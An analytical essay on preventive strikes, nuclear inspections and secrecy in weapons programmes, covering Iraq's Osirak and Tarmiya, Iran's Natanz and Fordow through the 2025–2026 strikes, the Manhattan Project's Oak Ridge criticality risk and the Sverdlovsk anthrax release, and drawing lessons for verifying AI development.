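By the Gulf War, Tarmiya had 8 working separators out of a planned 70. At full capacity, the plant was meant to make 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Iraq declared a total output of about 600 grams, enriched on average to only 4%. Davis and Kay nevertheless thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, and Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Iraq's failure to get nuclear weapons, which the raid's supporters credit to the raid, therefore owed at least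 as much to Saddam's mistake in invading Kuwait.

### Attacks on other nuclear programmes

Few governments have attacked a nuclear programme, so generalising from Iraq is difficult. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials, mostly during wars. The only two peacetime strikes up to 2012 were Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007.

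To find out why states attack nuclear programmes, Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Attacks were more likely if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, and if the country building the bomb had an autocratic government. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. Another team reran the data and code from the version published in 2010 and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict. This rules out a calculation error, but the estimate still rests on a small number of attacks.

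*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) reports that some attacks hindered the target's nuclear programme. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their key facilities in one place and depended on foreign help. After the Osirak raid, France refused to keep helping Iraq, which may have hurt Iraq more than losing the reactor. An attacker can't expect the same success against sites it doesn't know about, or against a country such as Iran that has spread out its facilities and buried some of them.

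In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A country that has barely started may find rebuilding too expensive. One that can already make its own bomb material will recover sooner and may decide that it needs a deterrent. Iraq doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because its programme was still at a fairly early stage in 1981 but continued after the raid, helped by oil money. A leading AI state would be advanced, with its own experts and copies of its models, so her argument implies that bombing a data centre would delay it less than the Osirak raid delayed Iraq.

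Iraq's experience supports the view that a preventive strike can make a government more determined and more secretive. It offers little guidance on how a rival as strong as the attacker would respond. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981 and did not strike back at Israel. The United States or China could retaliate within hours, and might do so as well as hiding its AI development, or instead of hiding it. The Allies did attack the German nuclear programme during the Second World War, but they were already fighting Germany. None of the countries whose facilities were hit in these studies had nuclear weapons, so the finding that retaliation does not deter attackers may not apply to nuclear powers.

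### The failure of inspections and the 1997 reforms

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s while Iraq was developing its separators in other buildings there. Their job was to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, not to search the site. The agency could demand special inspections but had never done so, and no government requested one in Iraq or gave it evidence that would have justified one. Its policy was not to work with intelligence agencies. Davis and Kay suggest that politics may also have helped Iraq escape scrutiny, since the United States was leaning towards Iraq in its war with Iran and the IAEA was annoyed with Israel about the raid.

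Intelligence agencies did little better. Early in the Gulf War, an American plane that had been diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya, which analysts thought might be a centrifuge or missile plant. Hundreds of Iraqis then rushed to remove equipment, which convinced the Americans that the site was important enough to destroy, although they still did not know what it was for.

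After the war the Security Council required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq moved equipment from site to site to try to deceive them. On 28 June 1991 guards refused to let a team into a military compound at Al Fallujah, but allowed some members to climb a water tower, where they saw about 100 trucks leaving at the back. Inspectors chased and photographed the convoy, and Iraqi security men fired at them. The trucks were carrying parts of the separators, and Iraq soon admitted to its enrichment programmes.

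Iraq continued to deny that it was designing a weapon until September, when a team led by Kay found documents in Baghdad describing one. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with copies. By then, a defector, satellite images and tips from governments had helped inspectors learn more in a few months than routine safeguards had revealed in a decade.

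The IAEA used these lessons to reform its inspections. In May 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, an optional addition to a state's existing safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must describe all the buildings on its nuclear sites, factories that make centrifuge parts, and relevant research, even if that research involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can demand access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the buildings next door. Inspectors can also take samples of dust, which may contain traces of secret enrichment.

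The discovery of Iraq's deception led to better cooperation among other countries, and more than 140 now have a protocol in force. But a government that plans to cheat can refuse to sign one, and inspectors still need a reason to look at an undeclared site. An AI agreement would face the same problem with undeclared data centres. The reforms also depended on unusual luck, since Iraq had lost a war and could not easily keep inspectors out.

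The lies did lasting damage to Iraq. International inspectors and sanctions ended its nuclear weapons programme after 1991, and Iraq never restarted it. Yet in February 2003, a month before the United States invaded, Hamza told CNN viewers that inspections could not disarm Saddam and that only his removal would solve the problem. By then Iraq was telling the truth when it denied having a nuclear weapons programme, but its record of deception made the denial easy to dismiss.

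## Iran's nuclear programme under sabotage and air strikes

Iran's enemies have tried most of the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues list for stopping an AI project, including a computer worm, covert sabotage and bombing. They have also killed Iranian nuclear scientists. Iran hid some of its nuclear work during these years, but in 2015 it accepted unusually intrusive inspections while the United States and Israel were openly discussing air strikes. As of early December 2026, it is keeping inspectors out of nearly all its nuclear sites, and nobody outside Iran knows for certain where its most highly enriched uranium is.

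### Natanz and Fordow

Iran kept its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, secret until an exiled opposition group revealed it in August 2002. Building it in secret did not necessarily violate Iran's terms with the IAEA, which at the time required Iran to describe a new plant only about 180 days before uranium arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule that required it to report a plant as soon as it decided to build one, but it stopped applying that rule in March 2007.

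On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Western intelligence agencies already knew about the plant, and the American, British and French leaders revealed it four days later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) quotes Iran's explanation that military threats had increased, that Natanz was among the targets, and that Iran wanted a "contingency enrichment plant" so that an attack would not interrupt its work. Governments rarely say so plainly that fear of a preventive strike shaped a secret facility. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, gave the same reason for its underground sites in November 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

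This explanation suits Iran, and its dates are doubtful. Iran said its atomic energy organisation received the site in the second half of 2007 and then began building the plant. Satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran said the site was one of several emergency centres it had already prepared, which could account for the early digging. But several governments told the IAEA that design work on the plant itself had started in 2006, when Iran still accepted the stricter reporting rule. A decision in late 2007 would have come after Iran had stopped applying it. (The IAEA held that the rule was binding either way.)

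Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but possibly enough to make material for one bomb a year. Western governments therefore suspected a military purpose. Fear of attack explains why Iran built the plant inside a mountain, but it explains the secrecy less well, since rock protects a plant whether or not inspectors visit it. Secrecy helped protect the plant during construction, but it would also have helped Iran make a bomb.

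Fordow was buried but open to inspectors from October 2009 until June 2025. In September 2026 Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, argued that putting nuclear facilities in a safe place should not count as concealment (Mehr News Agency, *Military attacks cannot destroy Iran nuclear science*). He is right about Fordow after 2009, but Iran had concealed the plant before then. The IAEA said the late declaration made it less confident that Iran had no other undeclared plants. As Iran later did at Fordow, a state could put its AI data centres underground and still let inspectors check what ran on them.

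### Stuxnet and the killing of scientists

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggested that the Stuxnet worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, had broken them. The evidence was an unusually high failure rate, which did not clearly show sabotage because Iranian centrifuges often broke anyway. However, Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed Iran's nuclear organisation, confirmed that "Westerners" had sent a virus to its nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*.

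Some officials in the Obama administration reportedly put the delay from Stuxnet at 18 months to two years. Outside analysts have mostly been more sceptical. Albright and colleagues concluded in 2011, according to the Iran Times, that Stuxnet had slowed the expansion of Natanz without delaying the build-up of low-enriched uranium. They added that losing 1,000 centrifuges could still hurt the programme, because Iran might have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in total. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage inconclusive and thinks the worm may even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), the worm exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and Iran then installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels.

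Production figures mostly support the sceptics. By Iran's own estimate, Natanz made 924 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas between November 2008 and October 2009, or about 80 a month, bringing its total output to 1,763 kilograms. By early 2013 the total was 8,271 kilograms, a figure that the Cato Institute, an American think tank, cites as evidence that Stuxnet achieved little. Output over those three years or so therefore averaged about 165 kilograms a month, twice the earlier rate. Iran might have made still more without the worm, but the worm did not stop the programme from growing.

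Inspectors kept their access to Natanz throughout and counted the centrifuges there. Outside analysts used these counts to estimate the damage, and whoever launched the worm could have used them to find out how well it had worked. Iran therefore had a reason to worry about inspections even if every inspector was honest.

Between 2010 and 2012 assassins also killed at least four Iranian scientists, most of them with known links to the nuclear programme, and Iran blamed Israel. Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived a bomb attack and then become head of Iran's nuclear organisation, told the IAEA in 2012 that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. Regular inspections continued, but inspectors also need to talk to staff. In 2009, for example, the IAEA had asked to meet the project manager and designers of the Fordow enrichment plant. Such requests become harder to grant when a list of key staff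 could help an assassin. Inspectors of an AI project might face the same difficulty.

### Why Iran agreed to inspections in 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, compared with about 90% for a weapon, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It would also remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and stop enriching at Fordow for 15 years. Inspectors gained access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. They also gained the wider rights of the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA had introduced after its failure in Iraq. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

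The United States and Israel had openly threatened force for years before the agreement, so threats do not always lead a state to hide its programme. It is harder to say whether these threats helped to produce the agreement.

Some supporters of military pressure argue that Iran negotiated because it feared an attack. The best evidence comes from September 2012, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line at the United Nations. He set it at the amount of 20% enriched uranium that would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran then kept its stock below that amount, partly by converting some of it from gas into a solid. Iran also needed the solid to make fuel for a research reactor, so this doesn't prove that the threat worked. Any effect also seems to have been narrow, because Iran kept adding centrifuges and low-enriched uranium. If the threat did work, inspectors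 helped by measuring the stock and reporting it every three months. There is no similar measure yet for how close an AI project is to a dangerous capability.

Sanctions are another possible explanation. In 2012 American and European sanctions cut deeply into Iran's oil income and its access to foreign banks. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency the following year after promising to improve relations and the economy, and his government reached an interim deal within months. The terms of the 2015 agreement fit this explanation well, since CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* describes them as nuclear limits in exchange for relief from sanctions. But sanctions did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment altogether, which Western governments had demanded for years.

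US officials began secret talks with Iran in Oman before Rouhani's election, and eventually accepted that Iran could keep a limited enrichment programme. European negotiators had refused to accept this in the failed talks between 2003 and 2005. Iran may also have become less confident that it could hide another enrichment plant, since foreign governments or exiles had exposed both Natanz and Fordow.

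All these pressures were present in 2012 and 2013, so their timing does not show which mattered most. Iran probably wanted a deal because of sanctions, and could accept one because of the American concession. The threat of an Israeli strike may have influenced Western governments more than Iran, because they wanted to avoid a war and so had reason to tighten sanctions and then compromise.

The agreement also gave Iran some protection, because a strike would have been hard to justify while inspectors were confirming that Iran was keeping its promises. The UN Security Council resolution endorsing the agreement affirmed that carrying it out would build confidence in the programme's peaceful purpose (reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The agreement provided for training to help Iran protect its nuclear sites against sabotage.

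### From the American withdrawal to the loss of cameras

Inspectors' access to Iran has widened and narrowed several times. Most of the changes before 2025 came when Iran started or stopped applying the Additional Protocol, on dates listed in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

| Period | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Declared sites, plus other places at short notice |
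| February 2006 to January 2016 | Mainly declared nuclear sites |
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declared sites, other places at short notice, and centrifuge workshops |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared nuclear sites, with much less access elsewhere |
| Since June 2025 | Bushehr power station, and other undamaged sites for part of late 2025 |

Iran twice opened its programme widely to inspectors, each time after a negotiation. The first opening also came soon after the exposure of Natanz and the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq, so Iran had reasons to fear an attack too. That opening ended in February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. No bombing or known act of sabotage prompted its end.

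President Donald Trump left the 2015 agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in stages. But it kept allowing inspections under the Additional Protocol for nearly three years after the American withdrawal.

In July 2020 an explosion destroyed a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz. Iran soon announced publicly that it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. In November assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the leader of Iran's past weapons research. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law that required the country to enrich uranium to 20% and stop applying the Additional Protocol unless sanctions were eased. Supporters had been working on the bill before the killing, and its stated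 target was sanctions, but the assassination probably helped it pass.

Inspectors lost the wider access in February 2021. That April, Natanz lost power in what Iran called sabotage. According to Albright, a sudden loss of both main and backup power would have destroyed some centrifuges, because they have to slow down gradually (Zetter, *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*). Iran responded within days by enriching to 60% for the first time. After an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June, Iran removed the IAEA's cameras, suggested that saboteurs might have exploited them, and refused for months to let inspectors install new ones.

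Inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, which made later attacks harder to assess. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes of June 2025 put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Without that access, inspectors could not say how many more Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

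### The strikes of June 2025

In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had broken its inspection obligations in the past. It found no evidence of a current illicit nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran told the agency the same day that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing before they could go. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that inspectors still do not know the plant's exact location.

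The United States joined the attack on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the three enrichment plants known to be operating were destroyed or badly damaged. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the strikes had considerably delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons, but that Iran had enough knowledge to rebuild. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost every day before the war, but afterwards outsiders could hardly see what remained of the programme.

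The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. By November inspectors had visited many undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, according to a statement by Grossi (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA's board then passed another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had already called the agreement void. This reversal followed diplomatic pressure rather than a new attack, although Iran still feared one.

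In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again two days after the second meeting.

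### War and the missing uranium

The war that began on 28 February damaged more nuclear sites and again halted inspections. Iran reported several attacks on the grounds of the Bushehr nuclear power station, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from its reactor. The strikes themselves created a danger, separate from any effect secrecy had on the programme's safety.

The heaviest fighting subsided in April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that envisaged diluting Iran's enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, according to a later IAEA report whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak published. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in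 20 years.

The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the first war began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. If enriched further, the stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are also unknown. By mid-November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed enrichment plants.

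In late 2025 Grossi estimated that all the 60% enriched uranium was still at the bombed sites, and saw no satellite evidence of renewed enrichment, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute. But the IAEA later saw regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, and the whole stock is small enough to move by truck. Inspectors cannot find the uranium, which is a serious gap in verification but does not show that Iran is building a bomb.

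Iran argues that the United States could use inspectors' information to choose targets, according to ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*. The argument has some force, because the United States has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, and an honest report of where the uranium is would help an attacker find it. Western governments reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from visiting. This doesn't contradict Iran's complaint, which is mainly about what might happen after the visit.

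But fear of attack does not fully explain which sites Iran has closed to inspectors. Inspectors visited Bushehr in June, September and October 2026, even though Iran had reported attacks there, but they could not visit the Tehran Research Reactor, which the 2025 strikes had left undamaged. Iran probably sees little risk in showing inspectors Bushehr, an ordinary power station that runs on foreign fuel, and may be withholding access elsewhere to use in negotiations.

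The Institute for Science and International Security reported in November 2026 that Iran was quickly building an underground complex between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (Report, 2026) dates the first signs of construction to December 2025. The complex might be a missile base, but the institute could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Pickaxe Mountain has tunnels up to 100 metres deep, and the IAEA has no access to it. Iran says no nuclear work is happening there. According to the Russian news agency Interfax, Trump said on 26 November that any new American attack would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain.

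### When a threat leads to openness

Iran faced threats both before the 2015 agreement and in 2026, but opening up would probably have had very different results in the two periods. Let *L* be the loss a state would suffer from an attack. The chance of an attack is *h* if the state hides its programme and *o* if it opens up. Let *B* be the value of what rivals offer in return for openness, such as relief from sanctions, and *K* the value of what the state would have to give up. Openness is the better choice when *B* + (*h* − *o*)*L* is greater than *K*.

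A more damaging threat strengthens the case for openness if openness makes an attack less likely, but not if openness has no effect on the chance of an attack. If inspections help an attacker find targets without making it less likely to order an attack, *o* is greater than *h*, and a more damaging threat encourages hiding.

In 2015 Iran could expect sanctions relief, and had good reason to think complying with the nuclear deal would lower the risk of being bombed. Trump's withdrawal from the deal in 2018 made American promises less credible. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 then suggested that neither regular inspections nor negotiations would protect Iran. Iran had done undeclared nuclear work in the past and had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, so its enemies did not regard it as an innocent state that had opened itself to inspection. But a government in Iran's position would now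 have to ask what it could gain from further openness.

The United States and China could retaliate far more heavily than Iran, so each has less reason to expect that inspections would lead to bombing. Inspections could still expose them to covert sabotage, because a rival that learned from inspectors where an AI model was being trained could secretly try to corrupt it. A promise not to attack an inspected AI project would therefore have to cover hacking and other sabotage as well as missiles, and the project's owner would need a way to check whether the other side had kept it.

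## Safety and accidents in secret weapons programmes

The Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme both withheld information from people whose lives depended on it. Participants and investigators later described in some detail what went wrong and who could have noticed, so these cases can help show how secrecy affects safety. They are not evidence about whether threats lead governments to hide weapons programmes, because neither government acted out of fear of a preventive strike. The United States wanted to keep Germany from learning about the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty for most of the period covered here.

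### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project divided its work between sites. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bomb. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the much more common uranium-238. Senior staff at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and most of the workers did not know what they were making. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, says in *Los Alamos From Below* that the army wanted it that way.

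The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the danger while looking into an unrelated problem. Oak Ridge staff kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 they had, even with instructions from Los Alamos, so he insisted on going to see what they were doing. The army at first refused, because its policy was to keep everything Los Alamos knew in one place. When Segrè got in, he saw workers wheeling a tank of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. They told him they would handle the purified uranium the same way.

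A chain reaction starts when each uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split at least one more. The army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required (20 kilograms, as Feynman remembered it) and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman says that in water less than a hundredth as much uranium would be enough. A chain reaction at the plant would have released a burst of radiation that could kill anyone nearby, but it would not have caused a bomb-sized explosion.

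Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to go through the whole Oak Ridge plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely accumulate, one for solutions and the other, under Feynman, for dry powder in boxes. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but had missed another stack on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so two stacks that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

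The simple remedies were to space the boxes out and to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give staff these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied, as Oppenheimer had coached him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff fully understood the danger. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. Feynman was probably right that rules alone would have failed, since a worker who has only memorised a safe distance between boxes has no reason to consider boxes in the next room.

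A few months later, Feynman went back to check the new design. He could not read the blueprints and was too embarrassed to say so, so he pointed at a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and found a flaw. Feynman's question was pure luck, but the engineers would not have heard it if the army had kept him out.

Feynman told these stories for laughs long after the war, and he probably exaggerated in claiming that the plant would have blown up. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms his main point, that he helped engineers at Oak Ridge work out how to store material without starting a chain reaction. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* dates the visit to 1944 and places it at the Y-12 plant.

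By then, other people at Oak Ridge understood chain reactions very well. Snell and Weinberg (1964), in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor*, describe how physicists there started up a reactor before dawn on 4 November 1943. A graphite reactor works by slowing neutrons, so they could have explained the danger of water to the staff at Y-12. But even these specialists made an error in the dangerous direction when they overestimated how much uranium their own reactor would need, and the chain reaction started sooner than they expected.

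Compartmentalisation caused trouble inside Los Alamos too. The army had recruited young technicians to run calculations on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers meant, and they completed three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, and they completed nine problems in the next three months, a ninefold increase in speed. Some of the improvement must have come from other changes, because Feynman had just replaced a supervisor who was neglecting the work, and the group had learned to run several problems at once. But the technicians also began inventing better methods, including a way to correct an error without stopping the whole calculation. They now knew that a higher pressure meant a bigger explosion, which presumably made it easier to notice when a result looked wrong.

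### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The same project also carefully studied a much larger danger. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to react, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought even Nazi rule would be better than risking it, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

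Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview that Edward Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. (The Physics Forums user undefined314 quotes the passage.) Teller, Konopinski and a colleague set out the calculations in a 1946 report, LA-602.

They compared the energy that a region of hot air gains each second from reactions between nitrogen nuclei, *G*, with the energy it loses each second as radiation from fast-moving electrons, *L*. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. The fire can spread only if *G* is greater than *L*.

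Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react when they collide, so the physicists assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. They supposed that every direct hit caused a reaction and set the energy released by each reaction deliberately high, at 17.7 million electronvolts. Even then, energy loss (*L*) was greater than energy gain (*G*) at every temperature. The margin became uncomfortably small at extreme temperatures, but reaching them would have taken a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, and a further cooling effect would then have stopped the reaction. The physicists still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

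This was good safety work, and several things made it possible. The problem was basic physics, so a few theorists could work on it without information from other sites. Los Alamos was also much more open internally than the project as a whole. New arrivals learned what the theorists already knew about the bomb, and senior scientists looked for people who would contradict them. Bethe tried out ideas on Feynman, who told him when they were crazy, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked for Feynman for the same reason. The physicists also had a strong motive to get the answer right, because a mistake could have killed them along with everyone else.

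Until the government declassified the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, only people with security clearance could check it. The rest of the world had no say in whether the remaining uncertainty was acceptable. The report is dated 1946, but the first nuclear test took place in July 1945, so the officials who approved the test must have relied on earlier versions of the argument. In Germany, Werner Heisenberg faced the same question and could not guarantee that the atmosphere was safe. The danger threatened both countries, but the two teams were enemies and had no way to compare their answers.

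### What Soviet spies learned

Secrecy kept most workers at Oak Ridge from knowing the site's purpose, but it did not keep the Manhattan Project's technical details from the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the project. One source, Russell McNutt, supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge. Soviet scientists received the design of the plutonium bomb from two different spies, which reassured them that it was not American disinformation, and they copied it for their own first bomb.

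The essay gives several reasons why American counterintelligence failed. Several agencies shared the job, the project was in too much of a hurry to be choosy about whom it hired, and its leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. Secrecy towards Congress and the public was thus partly an end in itself. It removed a check on the project but did little to protect it from a foreign rival.

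Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union some time, though the essay estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb within a few years without it. The United States also revealed a good deal by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, within a week of bombing Hiroshima.

Spying spread knowledge but did little for safety. Soviet scientists could copy an American design, but they couldn't openly ask its designers about a fault or warn them if they found one. The essay argues that spying on AI projects could reduce safety, because it would narrow the leader's advantage and increase hostility between the rivals.

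### A ban without inspectors

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, and in November President Richard Nixon ended the American programme. The British draft prohibited research on such weapons and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but set up no inspection system to check compliance.

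The Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its own programme at that time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the expansion partly to rivalry with other powers and partly to the scientists themselves. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and some biologists used the military's interest in weapons to get support for genetic engineering. Soviet leaders may also have assumed that the United States would cheat. If so, inspections might have reassured them, because the Americans had destroyed their stockpile.

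Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes with a civilian cover story. Even its managers lacked the clearance to learn about the main decisions. The secrecy was older than the treaty. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, boasted that his country was "fully prepared" to use biological weapons against an aggressor. His colleagues considered this a serious indiscretion because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons.

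The programme had already had one alarming accident. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a military institute near Moscow, unknowingly infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine. He travelled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people. All three died. The local health authorities acted quickly and stopped the disease from spreading further. The government decided that the institute was a danger to Moscow and moved it to an island in a lake. But in 1946 it built a new biological weapons facility, Compound 19, at Sverdlovsk, a city that had 1.2 million people by the time of the next serious accident.

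### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On Monday 2 April 1979 a cloud of anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19 and drifted south-east over the city. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but it often kills people who inhale the spores. The best-known explanation for the escape comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States. *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*, in The National Interest, repeats his account that a technician removed a clogged filter and left a note that it needed replacing, but nobody replaced it in time. Alibek's account is second-hand, and his date of 30 March does not fit the later evidence. In *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis*, Guillemin (2002) considers the missing filter a likely cause, but notes another theory that the whole filtration system was inadequate.

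Doctors in the city did not know that anyone was working with anthrax nearby. Veterinary laboratories began confirming the disease in sheep on about 5 April. On 7 and 8 April hospital doctors noticed that apparently healthy workers from the south-east of the city were dying suddenly, but they do not seem to have heard about the sheep. Some hospital staff feared an infectious disease and refused to come to work. On 10 April the pathologist Faina Abramova recognised the signs of anthrax during an autopsy, and a laboratory confirmed it the next day, by which time 21 people had died.

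The army may not have realised at first that spores had escaped. But one of Compound 19's employees fell ill on 7 April and died two days later. Guillemin argues that the animal cases alone should have alerted the army. It let health officials conclude that people had eaten infected meat.

Officials then ran a large, well-organised campaign against the wrong cause. They confiscated meat at roadblocks, disinfected kitchens and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, though it is unclear how much a vaccine helps someone who has already inhaled spores. They gave antibiotics to patients' households, but not to everyone who had been under the cloud. Burial teams kept families away from the bodies without explaining why, and some relatives feared that the authorities had taken the dead away for political crimes.

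Prompt information from the army could have saved lives, because inhaled anthrax sometimes takes weeks to develop. In the case table that investigators later published, at least 23 of those who died did not fall ill until 13 April or later, after the laboratory had identified the disease. There was still time to give them antibiotics, though these might not have saved them all. Another 17 people died without going to hospital, and some might have taken a fever more seriously if they had known they had breathed in anthrax.

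### How outsiders traced the source

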